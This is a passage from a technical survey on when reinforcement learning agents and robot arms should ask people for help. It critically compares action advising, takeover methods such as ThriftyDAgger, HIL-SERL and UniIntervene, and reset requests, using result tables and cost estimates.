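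These gaps are small, and another training run could reverse them. The 61% success rate has a reported standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Individual successes and failures would produce that figure, so it does not measure the variation between runs. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking and avoided bursts of questions that might tire a person. That claim also needs testing across several random seeds.

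### Asking when uncertain

*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of using uncertainty to decide when a deep reinforcement learning agent should ask for help. In their method, Active DQN, the agent asks when its uncertainty is higher than a set share of its recent uncertainty values. They used four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), driving a weak car out of a valley (Mountain Car) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander).

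For each request, the teacher gave the agent up to five consecutive actions, which the agent carried out. Training also pushed the Q-value of the teacher's action above those of the alternatives. The agent's budget in Acrobot was 100 teacher actions, fewer than the teacher needed for one average attempt. In Lunar Lander, the budget was 3,000 actions, equivalent to about four landings.

The experiment measured uncertainty in two ways, by the disagreement within an ensemble of ten value estimates and by the variance from a noisy network. The table gives the median number of environment steps needed to solve each task over 20 runs.

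| Task (teacher actions allowed) | Measure | No help | Early | Random | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole (200) | Ensemble | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,500 | 7,000 |
| Acrobot (100) | Ensemble | 57,000 | 45,000 | 31,000 | 25,000 |
| Mountain Car (500) | Ensemble | 210,000 | 170,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 |
| Lunar Lander (3,000) | Ensemble | 260,000 | 310,000 | 217,500 | 205,000 |
| Cart-Pole (200) | Noisy network | 13,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
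| Acrobot (100) | Noisy network | 114,000 | 73,000 | 55,000 | 8,000 |
| Mountain Car (500) | Noisy network | 190,000 | 295,000 | 170,000 | 230,000 |
| Lunar Lander (3,000) | Noisy network | 355,000 | 500,000 | 160,000 | 47,500 |

The benefit of asking when uncertain depended on both the task and how uncertainty was measured. With the ensemble, most of the reduction in steps came from having some help spread over time. In Mountain Car, asking at random cut the number of steps by 52% compared with no help, and asking when uncertain cut the remaining steps by 15%. With the noisy network, asking when uncertain made a very large difference in Acrobot and Lunar Lander, but in Mountain Car an agent that did so was slower than one that never asked.

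Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for each task from four values, which may have favoured their method, although they report that most choices performed similarly. They do not give the spread around these medians.

With the ensemble, 100 teacher actions in Acrobot saved 32,000 steps compared with learning alone, or 320 steps per action. The saving per action was 250 steps in Mountain Car, 18 in Lunar Lander and only 5 in Cart-Pole. A person's help would reduce the total cost of learning only if demonstrating one action cost less than running the steps it saved.

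The teachers were deliberately imperfect, and their average scores were too low to count as solving the tasks. The agents could outperform their teachers because they also learned from reward. Chen and colleagues then compared teachers in Lunar Lander. The uncertainty-based agent learned nearly as well from a consistent but weak teacher as from a perfect one. It did noticeably worse with a strong teacher that acted at random 40% of the time. An agent that received all its demonstrations before training did poorly with both imperfect teachers.

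Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) tested RCMP in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. This method asks for advice when several value estimates from one network disagree by more than a fixed amount. They compared it with no help, random advice, and Torrey and Taylor's rule, under which the teacher watches every step and advises when a wrong move would lose a lot of reward.

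In the grid task, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and an optimal teacher could advise it for up to 700 steps. Once the agent became uncertain, the advice continued until the end of the episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, averaged across 200 runs, RCMP earned more reward than random advice or no help. It matched the rule that requires a teacher to watch the agent, while using less advice. With RCMP, a human teacher would also not have to watch.

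The other task was the video game Pong, with 3 million training steps and 20 runs. RCMP had the best learning curve and again used the least advice. It began to outperform learning without help only after about a million steps, long after it had stopped asking, because an agent has to learn a sequence of moves before it starts winning points. The shaded bands around these curves are 60% confidence intervals, which make the methods look more clearly separated than the conventional 95% intervals would.

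RCMP asked for advice mainly near the beginning of training, when its value estimates disagreed most. Its advantage over random advice may therefore have come partly from asking early. Da Silva and colleagues did not include an agent that used up its advice budget at the start, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of asking early from the benefit of asking in uncertain states.

### Why early asking is a strong baseline

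An early answer from the teacher can influence more of the agent's learning than a later one, and it can lead the agent to its first reward. Following the teacher for many steps in a row also helps, because one good move in the middle of a long route rarely leads to the goal.

The replay memory prolongs the effect. In the five simplified Atari games used by Ilhan and colleagues, the memory held 100,000 steps. A student that used its budget of 50,000 pieces of advice at the start trained at first only on the teacher's moves. Those moves still made up half of the memory at step 100,000, and the last of them left it at about step 150,000.

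The same paper shows how much the timing of questions can matter. In the nine-by-nine grid with pits, students trained for 100,000 steps with a budget of 5,000 answers. Asking early worked reasonably well, as did asking based on uncertainty or novelty. Asking at random did no better than getting no help, because the student kept interrupting the teacher's route with its own moves.

With a budget of 50,000 answers, early asking meant constant help for the first half of training, and the student's performance collapsed. A student that always follows the teacher doesn't learn what its own preferred moves would do. Suppose it wrongly assigns a value of 0.9 to stepping into a pit. The teacher never takes that step, so no experience corrects the value, and the student steps into the pit when it has to act alone. More help can therefore reduce final accuracy when the agent learns from reward, an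 effect the cube-picking arm did not show.

The Atari experiments ran for 1.5 million steps. The table gives each method's final score relative to early asking, averaged over the five games.

| Query budget | No help | Random | Uncertainty | State novelty | Advice novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | −35.0% | +5.6% | +9.7% | +17.0% | +20.3% |
| 250,000 | −33.0% | +15.9% | +12.1% | +10.8% | +17.1% |

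On average, any kind of advice was much better than none. Advice novelty, which treats a state as new until the student has received advice there, had the best average with both budgets. But with the smaller budget, its final score was significantly higher than that of random asking in only one of the five games.

With the larger budget, random asking overtook uncertainty-based asking in final score. Ilhan and colleagues had tuned the thresholds for the smaller budget, and none of the methods planned how to use the extra answers. Random asking left the student in control for more steps, which protected it from too much advice. Random asking also scored 45% higher than early asking in Breakout, where the teacher's advice is often just to wait while the ball travels, but 33% lower in Asterix, where following the teacher for long stretches may be important.

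In these experiments, a "random" student asks with a probability of one half at every step until its budget is gone. With a budget of 50,000 answers, that takes about 100,000 steps, or 7% of training. This baseline is therefore early asking at half the rate. It doesn't measure how well the student would do if it spread the same questions evenly over the whole of training.

### A teacher who arrives late

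Early asking can start whenever the teacher becomes available, but an uncertainty trigger depends on what the student has learned by then. In Ilhan and colleagues' test with a late teacher, the student spent the first 25,000 steps, or at least 500 episodes, alone in the grid and usually didn't find the goal in any of them.

By the time the teacher arrives, the student can be nearly certain that no move has any value. Its chance of asking at each step was its uncertainty divided by a threshold of 0.001. If the uncertainty has fallen to 0.00002, the chance is 2% per step, or about one question in a full episode. One answer is unlikely to get the student to the goal, so its prediction doesn't change and it still rarely asks.

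Ordinary state novelty failed for a similar reason, because the student had already visited the states many times. Both triggers failed with a budget of 5,000 and still failed with 50,000. Advice novelty worked with both budgets, because every state still counted as new when the teacher arrived.

Advice novelty also tends to rise again in states where the student has not received advice for a while, because it updates on one recent example at a time. The student then occasionally asks again, which requires more questions but can help when a single answer hasn't changed the policy. If the person can only help during working hours, a builder could get part of the same benefit by making the agent ask for a fixed period at the start of each session.

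### Using each answer more than once

A student that receives advice in one state usually meets similar states later. Without a record of the advice, it may ask for nearly the same advice again. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) had the student train a separate network to predict the teacher's answers. The student first asks at every step until its advice budget runs out. Afterwards, when it would otherwise explore at random, it follows the predicted advice if the network's uncertainty is low. High uncertainty means that the student has no relevant advice to reuse.

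The student reuses advice in only about half of its episodes so that it still gathers experience from its own moves. The extra network made training at most about 10% longer in the setting tested.

The test used three Atari games, with 10,000 answers for 3 million steps, or one per 300 steps. The table's final column counts only predictions that matched what the teacher would have advised.

| Game | Final score: no help | Early | Early with reuse | Times the student reused advice | Correct reuses per answer |
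|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 67,198 | 3.7 |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 104,770 | 8.9 |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 72,581 | 5.0 |

Reusing advice gave the student several times as much guidance from the same budget, but more reuse did not consistently bring a larger gain in accuracy. Freeway had the most correct reuse but improved only slightly over early asking, whereas the Pong score doubled. In Enduro, the final scores were similar, but the student learned much faster with reuse. Each condition had three runs.

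Their second paper, *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), also used the prediction network to decide when to ask. The student asks when the network's prediction of the teacher's advice is uncertain and otherwise reuses the prediction. The threshold adjusts to the network's uncertainty on advice it already predicts correctly, so nobody has to tune it for each game. The network learns only from advice, so its uncertainty doesn't fall when the student practises alone. This should avoid the problem with a late teacher, although the experiments did not test this.

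In each of five Atari games, the teacher gave the student 25,000 answers over 5 million steps. The student reused this advice on 4.8% to 17.9% of the steps, depending on the game, which is about 240,000 to 895,000 times, or 10 to 36 times per answer. Between 74% and 95% of the reused actions matched the teacher's.

The paper isolates the effect of the asking rule by comparing the student with a version that had the same reuse schedule but used up its questions at the start. Asking when uncertain instead raised the final score from 1,102 to 1,184 in Enduro, from 11.2 to 11.8 in Pong and from 8,083 to 8,614 in Seaquest, but made almost no difference in Freeway or Q\*bert. These are averages of three runs, and the Seaquest scores with early asking had a standard deviation of about 1,100. Extending reuse beyond the initial exploration period had a larger effect in Q\*bert, raising the score from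 2,359 to 3,764 with early asking in both cases. Where the student's score improved clearly, it was mostly because it used the answers more often.

A later comparison with ten runs per condition supports this reading. Sahir, Das and colleagues (*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained students on the same five games and tested the student's own uncertainty as a trigger for asking, with and without reuse of earlier advice. In Pong without reuse, students finished with scores of 8.0 when they asked early, 9.1 when they asked at random and 9.4 when they asked while uncertain. The standard errors were between 1.1 and 1.9, so these differences are too small to rank the rules. With reuse, students that asked when uncertain scored 12.3, compared with 6.1 for students that had no help.

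When the student reused advice, Sahir and colleagues found no significant difference between asking based on the student's own uncertainty and asking based on the uncertainty of its model of the teacher. They had expected the student's own uncertainty to be the better guide. Asking on this basis spread the questions over a longer period but did not improve the student's performance.

In one of their games, Q\*bert, advice slowed the student down. Averaged over all of training, the student scored 1,463 without help, 780 with early asking and 874 with uncertainty alone. Combining reuse with uncertainty raised the average to 1,200, still below the score without help. By the end of training, however, the student with reuse scored 3,654 and the one without help 2,679, so stopping the comparison early would have made the advice look harmful.

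### Accuracy against queries

The table below gives the final accuracy and the number of queries allowed in three of the experiments. The cube-picking results are from Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, the simplified game results are from Ilhan and colleagues' study of advice novelty, and the full Atari game results are from İlhan and colleagues' second study of reuse. The selective rule is based on stalled progress in cube picking, on the student's uncertainty in the simplified games, and on uncertainty in the model of the teacher in the full games, where only the selective student reuses its advice.

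Scores are comparable only within a row. Without reuse, asking when uncertain beat both early and random asking by small margins in two of the five simplified games, Freeway and Space Invaders. With reuse, the selective student clearly beat both in Q\*bert and Seaquest and roughly matched the better of them in the other three full games.

| Task | Query limit | No help | Constant or early | Random | Selective |
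|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube picking (success) | About 5 per attempt | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Asterix, simplified | 50,000 | 11.3 | 23.7 | 16.0 | 21.7 |
| Breakout, simplified | 50,000 | 54.1 | 59.8 | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| Freeway, simplified | 50,000 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| Seaquest, simplified | 50,000 | 5.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 34.7 |
| Space Invaders, simplified | 50,000 | 124.5 | 127.5 | 126.7 | 129.2 |
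| Enduro | 25,000 | 1,066 | 1,131 | 1,171 | 1,184 |
| Freeway | 25,000 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Pong | 25,000 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Q\*bert | 25,000 | 3,155 | 2,278 | 2,529 | 3,814 |
| Seaquest | 25,000 | 4,496 | 6,538 | 5,033 | 8,614 |

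## Asking a person to take over a robot

A robot that handles physical objects may make ten movements a second, and the right movement depends on exactly where the last one left the gripper. Advice on a single action rarely helps much, so the person usually takes control for a while and then hands it back. Practice is also slower and more expensive than in a video game, so many of the systems below start from 20 to 30 recorded demonstrations instead of random movement.

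### What happens during a takeover

Suppose a robot arm is threading a ring over a post and the ring catches on the rim. Either the person notices the problem (human-gated) or the robot signals for help, for instance with a chime (agent-gated). The person then takes the controls, frees the ring and lines it up again. The takeover ends when the person releases the controls or the robot passes its test for taking back control.

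At each step, the system records the readings from the robot's cameras and joint sensors, the action the robot carried out, and whether the person or the robot chose it. A 40-step takeover gives 40 examples of what a person did in states the robot got into by itself. Demonstrations contain few such states, because a person who threads the ring correctly doesn't have to free it.

The policy can learn from these examples by imitation. It trains to reduce the difference between its own action and the human's in each recorded state:

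loss = average over human-controlled steps of ‖π(s) − a_human‖²

This formula includes neither the reward nor the robot's own steps. The robot copies a clumsy detour as faithfully as a good move, so the person's skill roughly limits how well it can perform. Reinforcement learning trains the Q-function on both the person's steps and the robot's, so the robot also learns from its own failures. If twisting the ring free leads to success more often than pulling it back, twisting ends up with the higher value, even if the person usually pulls.

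The methods below with "DAgger" in their names train the policy only by imitation. HIL-SERL and UniIntervene also learn from reward.

### Reinforcement learning with human corrections

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a human-gated system for physical robot arms. The operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations. While the robot practices, the operator watches and can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moves the arm in all directions. A classifier uses the camera images to assign a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

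The system keeps the demonstrations and the practice data in separate memories and draws half of every training batch from each. If the demonstrations contain 2,500 steps and the robot has practised for 25,000, each demonstration step appears in training ten times as often as each practice step. This keeps examples of success in the training data even when the robot has rarely succeeded by itself.

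The tasks included assembling parts of a computer, fitting a timing belt with two arms and flipping an object in a pan. Most policies succeeded nearly every time after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Luo and colleagues also trained imitation policies on the same number of demonstrations or corrections. On average, the policies trained with reinforcement learning succeeded twice as often as the imitation policies and completed the tasks 1.8 times as fast.

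SERL, an earlier system, uses demonstrations and reward but no corrections during practice. Luo and colleagues report that adding corrections was crucial, especially on tasks the robot could hardly learn from scratch. The sparse reward helps explain this. If a robot always jams the belt, a person can take over and guide it past the jam to its first reward. SERL's original tasks were simpler and shorter, so comparing the two systems' published success rates doesn't directly measure the benefit of corrections.

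The operator has to watch for the whole 1 to 2.5 hours, so HIL-SERL counts as constant help. It is still a common point of comparison, for example for *ReF-HIL* (2026), which uses 20 demonstrations followed by practice with SpaceMouse corrections and changes how the Q-function learns around the human's actions.

### From labelling every step to requesting help

Agent-gated takeovers developed mainly in imitation learning. A policy that only copies demonstrations tends to drift, because a small error puts the gripper somewhere it has not been before, the next action is a little worse, and the errors build up. A 2011 method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the robot act, asks the human for the correct action in every state the robot visits, and retrains on the growing dataset. This means 10,000 steps require 10,000 answers. People also find it hard to name the right action without moving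 the robot and seeing the result. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot and takes over when necessary.

SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second network to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If the network predicts that it would, the expert takes over. The prediction doesn't require asking the expert, who can do something else until then. In simulated driving, SafeDAgger needed fewer answers from the expert than DAgger and learned more efficiently.

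A different approach uses the robot's uncertainty. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, used dropout to find out how widely the robot's possible actions spread around the expert's. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), by the same researchers, replaced dropout with an ensemble of policies. *CubeDAgger* (2025) sets out its rule, under which the robot acts only if both conditions hold:

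|a_expert − a_robot| ≤ Δ_max

σ_robot ≤ σ_max

Here a_robot is the average of the actions that the networks propose, and σ_robot is their standard deviation. Suppose five networks propose speeds of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, and the expert would choose 0.12. The average is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so the robot acts if the limits are 0.05 and 0.02. If the networks instead propose 0.01, 0.06, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.21, the average is still 0.11 but the standard deviation is 0.07, so the expert acts. When the networks disagree this much, their average may be close to the expert's choice only by luck.

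The original EnsembleDAgger makes training safer but doesn't reduce the number of actions the expert must provide, because the first condition requires one at every step. Later robot experiments often use only the second condition, so the robot can call a person who isn't watching.

LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's rule for starting a takeover but waits longer before returning control, as in the fabric-folding experiment. It also adds small random errors to the human's movements so that the human demonstrates how to recover from a wider range of positions.

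Hoque and colleagues compared LazyDAgger, which uses selective takeovers, with DAgger, which uses constant labelling, on three simulated walking and running tasks. A trained program acted as the supervisor. LazyDAgger performed about as well as DAgger with 88% fewer supervisor actions, and it switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger. The experiment had three runs per condition and didn't include a robot that called for help at random, so we can't tell how much of the saving depended on good timing.

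### How ThriftyDAgger decides when to ask

A difference between the robot's action and the human's matters more in some situations than in others. An arm crossing empty space can take many paths, while one lowering a ring over a post has to be accurate. A novelty test alone would miss difficult situations that the robot has seen many times, so ThriftyDAgger tests for both novelty and risk.

Each of the five policies in an ensemble proposes an action. Novelty is the variance of these actions, averaged over the parts of the action, such as sideways movement and rotation.

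For risk, the robot learns a Q-function that estimates its chance of completing the task under its own policy:

risk(s) = 1 − Q_success(s, π(s))

The training target for Q_success is 1 in a state where the task is complete, and γ times the value of the next state otherwise. With γ = 0.9999, a guaranteed success 100 steps away has a value of 0.99, so the risk is close to the probability of failure. In simulation, the robot also runs ten test episodes alone after every 2,000 steps to train Q_success. The Q-function only helps decide whether the human or the robot should be in control, and the policy still learns by copying the human.

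Two rules control the switching:

ask for a takeover if novelty > δ_h or risk > β_h

return control if ‖a_robot − a_human‖² < δ_r and risk < β_r

The builder chooses the share of steps at which the robot should ask, such as 1%. The robot then sets δ_h so that 1% of its past novelty values lie above it, and β_h so that 1% of its past risk values lie above it. It sets δ_r to the average squared difference in states that the human has visited, and β_r to the median of its past risk values. A takeover that begins in one of the riskiest 1% of states therefore continues until the risk falls below the median, which tends to make takeovers long.

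### The peg-insertion experiment

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder within 175 steps. A person helped using a keyboard. Each interactive method started with the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. Another policy, trained by behaviour cloning, copied 45 demonstrations and had no takeovers.

The second and third columns give averages per successful training episode. The fourth gives the total human-controlled steps during the 10,000, calculated from the paper's totals. The last two give successes in 100 attempts without help and in 20 attempts with help available.

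| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Total human steps | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 1,540 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 996 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 2,555 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
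| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 936 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, and removing either test lowered its success rate by 24 percentage points. The human was in control for 42% of training steps, even though the target for asking was 1%. The target limits how often takeovers start, but not how long they last. ThriftyDAgger's takeovers lasted 49 steps on average, compared with 14 for HG-DAgger.

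The longer takeovers also gave ThriftyDAgger more data to learn from. Including the initial demonstrations, its policy trained on 6,840 human-controlled steps, 56% more than HG-DAgger's. Some of its 16-point lead may come from this extra data rather than better timing. The amount of data can't explain all the results, since the version without the novelty test had 5,242 human-controlled steps and succeeded only 49 times. A comparison with equal numbers of human steps would separate the two effects. The totals also come from a single training run for each method, so chance differences between runs could have affected them.

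### When fewer takeovers cost less

ThriftyDAgger asked for fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger but more than twice as many human actions. Which method took less human time depends on the switching delay. With a delay of *L* steps per takeover, the burdens per successful episode are:

ThriftyDAgger: 0.88L + 43.6

HG-DAgger: 1.49L + 20.3

The two are equal when *L* is 23.3/0.61, or about 38 steps, and ThriftyDAgger requires less human effort only if the delay is longer. If failed episodes are included, the break-even point is about 61 steps.

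The same calculation is possible for the paper's other two tasks, a simulated arm stacking blocks and a physical surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs.

| Task | HG-DAgger success | ThriftyDAgger success | Break-even, successful episodes | Break-even, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 38 steps | 61 steps |
| Block stacking | 56 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 44 steps | 28 steps |
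| Cable routing | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 steps | 12 steps |

On the surgical robot, a human action took about one second, so a delay of 10 to 12 seconds is enough to favour ThriftyDAgger. Someone called away from other work could easily take that long to respond. In a later study of peg insertion, people spent about two seconds on each keyboard action. At that speed, 38 steps take more than a minute, which is a long delay for someone whose robot controls are on the next screen.

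This calculation doesn't count the time HG-DAgger's operator spends watching. A successful HG-DAgger episode lasted about 117 steps, and the operator had to pay attention throughout. If watching takes as much effort per step as controlling, and the operator can take over without delay, an HG-DAgger episode takes as much effort as 117 steps of control. ThriftyDAgger then takes less effort as long as *L* is below about 84 steps. If watching takes half as much effort as controlling, that limit falls to about 29 steps. When watching is counted, ThriftyDAgger therefore takes less effort if switching is quick, but an operator who takes very long to switch might as well stay and watch.

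### Ten people and three robots

Agent gating should be more useful when one person supervises several robots. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated arms doing the peg-insertion task. With the agent-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing the game. Every participant used all four methods in random order, for 350 steps each.

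| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Time controlling robots (seconds) | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Total time (seconds) | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with either of the next best methods, and participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger needed fewer takeovers and fewer human actions than HG-DAgger, so its burden was lower whatever the switching delay, even without counting the time spent watching the robots. This differs from the training experiment, where one person watched one robot. Here, participants found it cumbersome to keep track of all three robots.

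Participants also rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two. They said SafeDAgger's robots repeatedly asked for help in very similar states and left them little time to make progress in the game. ThriftyDAgger still took up 58% of their time, so a person could hardly have supervised many more robots of this quality. Each condition lasted only about ten minutes, and the study measured how well people could supervise partly trained robots, so it provides little evidence of how much the robots would have learned from the help.

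### Asking a question before asking for a takeover

Sometimes the robot can do the task but doesn't know what the person wants. Told to put a cup in "a bin" when there are two, it needs an answer to a question and no physical help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* presents UPS, a system that separates these cases. The robot's policy proposes ten possible movements, a learned model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. The model then judges which results fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option. A threshold set by conformal prediction determines which options remain:

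- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person to clarify the instruction.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks for a takeover.

After the takeovers, a small network learns to correct the original policy's actions by imitating the human. The researchers compared UPS with HG-DAgger and with a version of EnsembleDAgger that requests human help when its networks' outputs differ. Two of the three tasks used a physical arm, and the third was simulated. The table gives the intervention rates.

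| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

UPS had the lowest rate in every task, but the researchers counted a question as a single step of human control because answering it is easier than moving the robot. This choice could change the result on the cup task. Suppose an attempt lasts 200 steps at ten steps a second, and the robot asks one question in half of its attempts. The difference between 0.06 and 0.10 is then eight steps per attempt. The two rates would be equal if each question counted as 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds, instead of one step. Reading and answering a question usually takes longer than that. However, HG-DAgger's rate omits the time the person spends watching, so UPS may still take less time overall.

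The rates leave out other human work. Before using UPS on the cup task, someone had to label the correct options at two stages of the task for each of 80 combinations of scene and instruction. UPS also needs recalibrating after the policy learns from takeovers.

After learning from the same number of takeovers, UPS succeeded on 80% of ambiguous cup instructions, compared with 55% for HG-DAgger and 50% for EnsembleDAgger. Each figure comes from 20 trials. UPS could ask what the person meant and choose among ten movements, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it collected better corrections. On clear instructions, UPS succeeded in 85% of trials before learning from any takeover.

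A robot can also ask a person to approve its plan. *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and Ferranti, 2025) tests a method of the same name on simulated and real robots that follow instructions in everyday language. When the robot is uncertain, it shows the teacher what it intends to do. If the plan is right, the teacher only has to approve it for it to become a new demonstration. The teacher can also relabel a plan so that it becomes a useful example. Even an unnecessary question therefore provides training data without a takeover.

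ASkDAgger adjusts its threshold to meet a target that the builder chooses. The target can be sensitivity (the share of bad plans on which the robot asks), specificity (the share of good plans on which it doesn't ask) or a minimum success rate. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are bad, and the robot asks for help on 18 of them and on 24 of the 80 good ones. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. With a lower threshold, the robot would catch more bad plans but also ask more unnecessary questions. ASkDAgger also trains the robot more often on some examples than others, depending on the robot's uncertainty, its past success and the age of each demonstration.

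### Letting the robot correct itself first

Another way to reduce takeovers is to have a program make most of the corrections. *UniIntervene* adds such a program to HIL-SERL. A value model estimates the robot's progress *V*, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The program then calculates how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, 0.005 per step:

R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9^i · (0.005 − gain i steps ago), for i = 0 to 7

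The program intervenes when its prediction of *R* is zero or higher. If *V* has been rising by 0.01 per step, every bracket is −0.005 and the robot carries on. If *V* has stayed at 0.4 for eight steps, every bracket is +0.005 and *R* is about 0.017, so the program intervenes. It uses eight steps so that it doesn't react to a brief dip in *V*, such as when the gripper lets go of a towel to get a better hold.

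To recover, the program searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier situations for the one most like the present. Each is paired with a better state that the robot reached later in the same run. A recovery policy, trained by imitation on earlier runs, then moves the arm towards that better state. The paper's main text describes these runs as past intervention episodes, while its appendix describes them more broadly as segments of earlier runs in which the estimated value rose. Where people had rescued the robot in those runs, the program reuses their work.

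The experiment covered five tasks on a physical arm. It also included a method called failure-aware reinforcement learning, which switches to its own recovery policy when it predicts a failure. Each cell gives the success rate after training, then the share of training steps under human control.

| Task | HIL-SERL | With failure prediction | With UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an eggplant | 90% / 28.7% | 85% / 20.4% | 95% / 10.0% |
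| Inserting a tube | 60% / 30.2% | 60% / 22.1% | 70% / 15.8% |
| Inserting a memory module | 85% / 32.3% | 75% / 27.9% | 95% / 12.1% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85% / 30.5% | 80% / 21.9% | 90% / 10.9% |
| Folding a towel | 85% / 49.8% | 85% / 30.9% | 90% / 24.1% |
| Average | 81% / 34.3% | 77% / 24.6% | 88% / 14.6% |

UniIntervene reduced the average intervention rate by 57%, with substantial reductions in every task. The evidence that it raised the success rate is weaker. Its success rate was seven percentage points higher than HIL-SERL's 81%, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 8.6%. Each task's success rate comes from 20 attempts, and the two methods differ by only one or two successes in each task. Across all 100 attempts, the seven-point difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily account for it.

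Further tests on the eggplant and memory-module tasks suggest that much of the reduction in interventions comes from having any automatic recovery. HIL-SERL's average intervention rate was 30.5%. A version of UniIntervene without the value estimate reduced it to 18.7%, and the full version reduced it to 11.1%.

A policy trained only to imitate 20 demonstrations picked up the eggplant in 95% of attempts, the same rate as UniIntervene, but inserted the memory module in only 10%. Corrections during training therefore seem worth the human effort mainly on precise tasks where demonstrations alone fail.

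The person's working time may fall by much less than 57%. During UniIntervene's training, a human still flags unsafe or unfamiliar situations and takes over, so somebody has to keep watching. The 14.6% also does not include any human work in the earlier runs that trained the recovery policy.

### Asking for a reset

Sometimes a robot needs a person only to restore the scene, without demonstrating anything. An arm that has knocked its cube off the table can't continue practising until somebody puts the cube back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method for these situations. The agent learns from reward and trains a classifier to estimate the probability that it can still return to its starting conditions. It asks for a reset when that probability falls below 0.5.

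The classifier needs labels, but a person doesn't have to check every step. Once the cube falls to the floor, it stays there until someone resets the scene. The person can therefore find when it fell by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half in which it must have fallen, and so on. For a recording of 30,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels, which the person gives when they come to reset the scene.

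PAINT also teaches the agent to avoid such accidents. It treats an irreversible state as if it gave slightly less than the lowest possible reward forever:

Q = (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

If the lowest reward is 0, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, pushing the cube off the table has a value of −10. Doing nothing has a value of at least 0, so the agent learns to keep the cube on the table.

In simulated object-handling tasks, the agent asked for about 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. On a physical robot taking ten steps a second, 3 million steps would take 83 hours, with a request about every 50 minutes. If each visit took two minutes, a person would spend a little over three hours helping, instead of watching for all 83. This saving of time depends on the classifier, which learns about irreversible states only after the agent has reached some. If it fails to recognise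 a new kind of accident, the robot may keep practising without its cube while nobody is watching.

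## Asking for comparisons to train a reward model

A person can compare an agent's behaviours without being able to operate the robot or being present while the agent practises. Kaufmann and colleagues survey only methods in which the agent carries on without waiting for feedback, which they consider key to making such training practical. Somebody can therefore answer a hundred questions in one sitting and interrupt their other work only once.

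When a human compares pairs to train a reward model, the builder usually fixes the number of questions, and selective querying means choosing which pairs to ask about. This differs from advice and takeovers, where the agent decides when to ask. The natural alternative to selective querying here is to choose pairs at random.

### From answers to a reward

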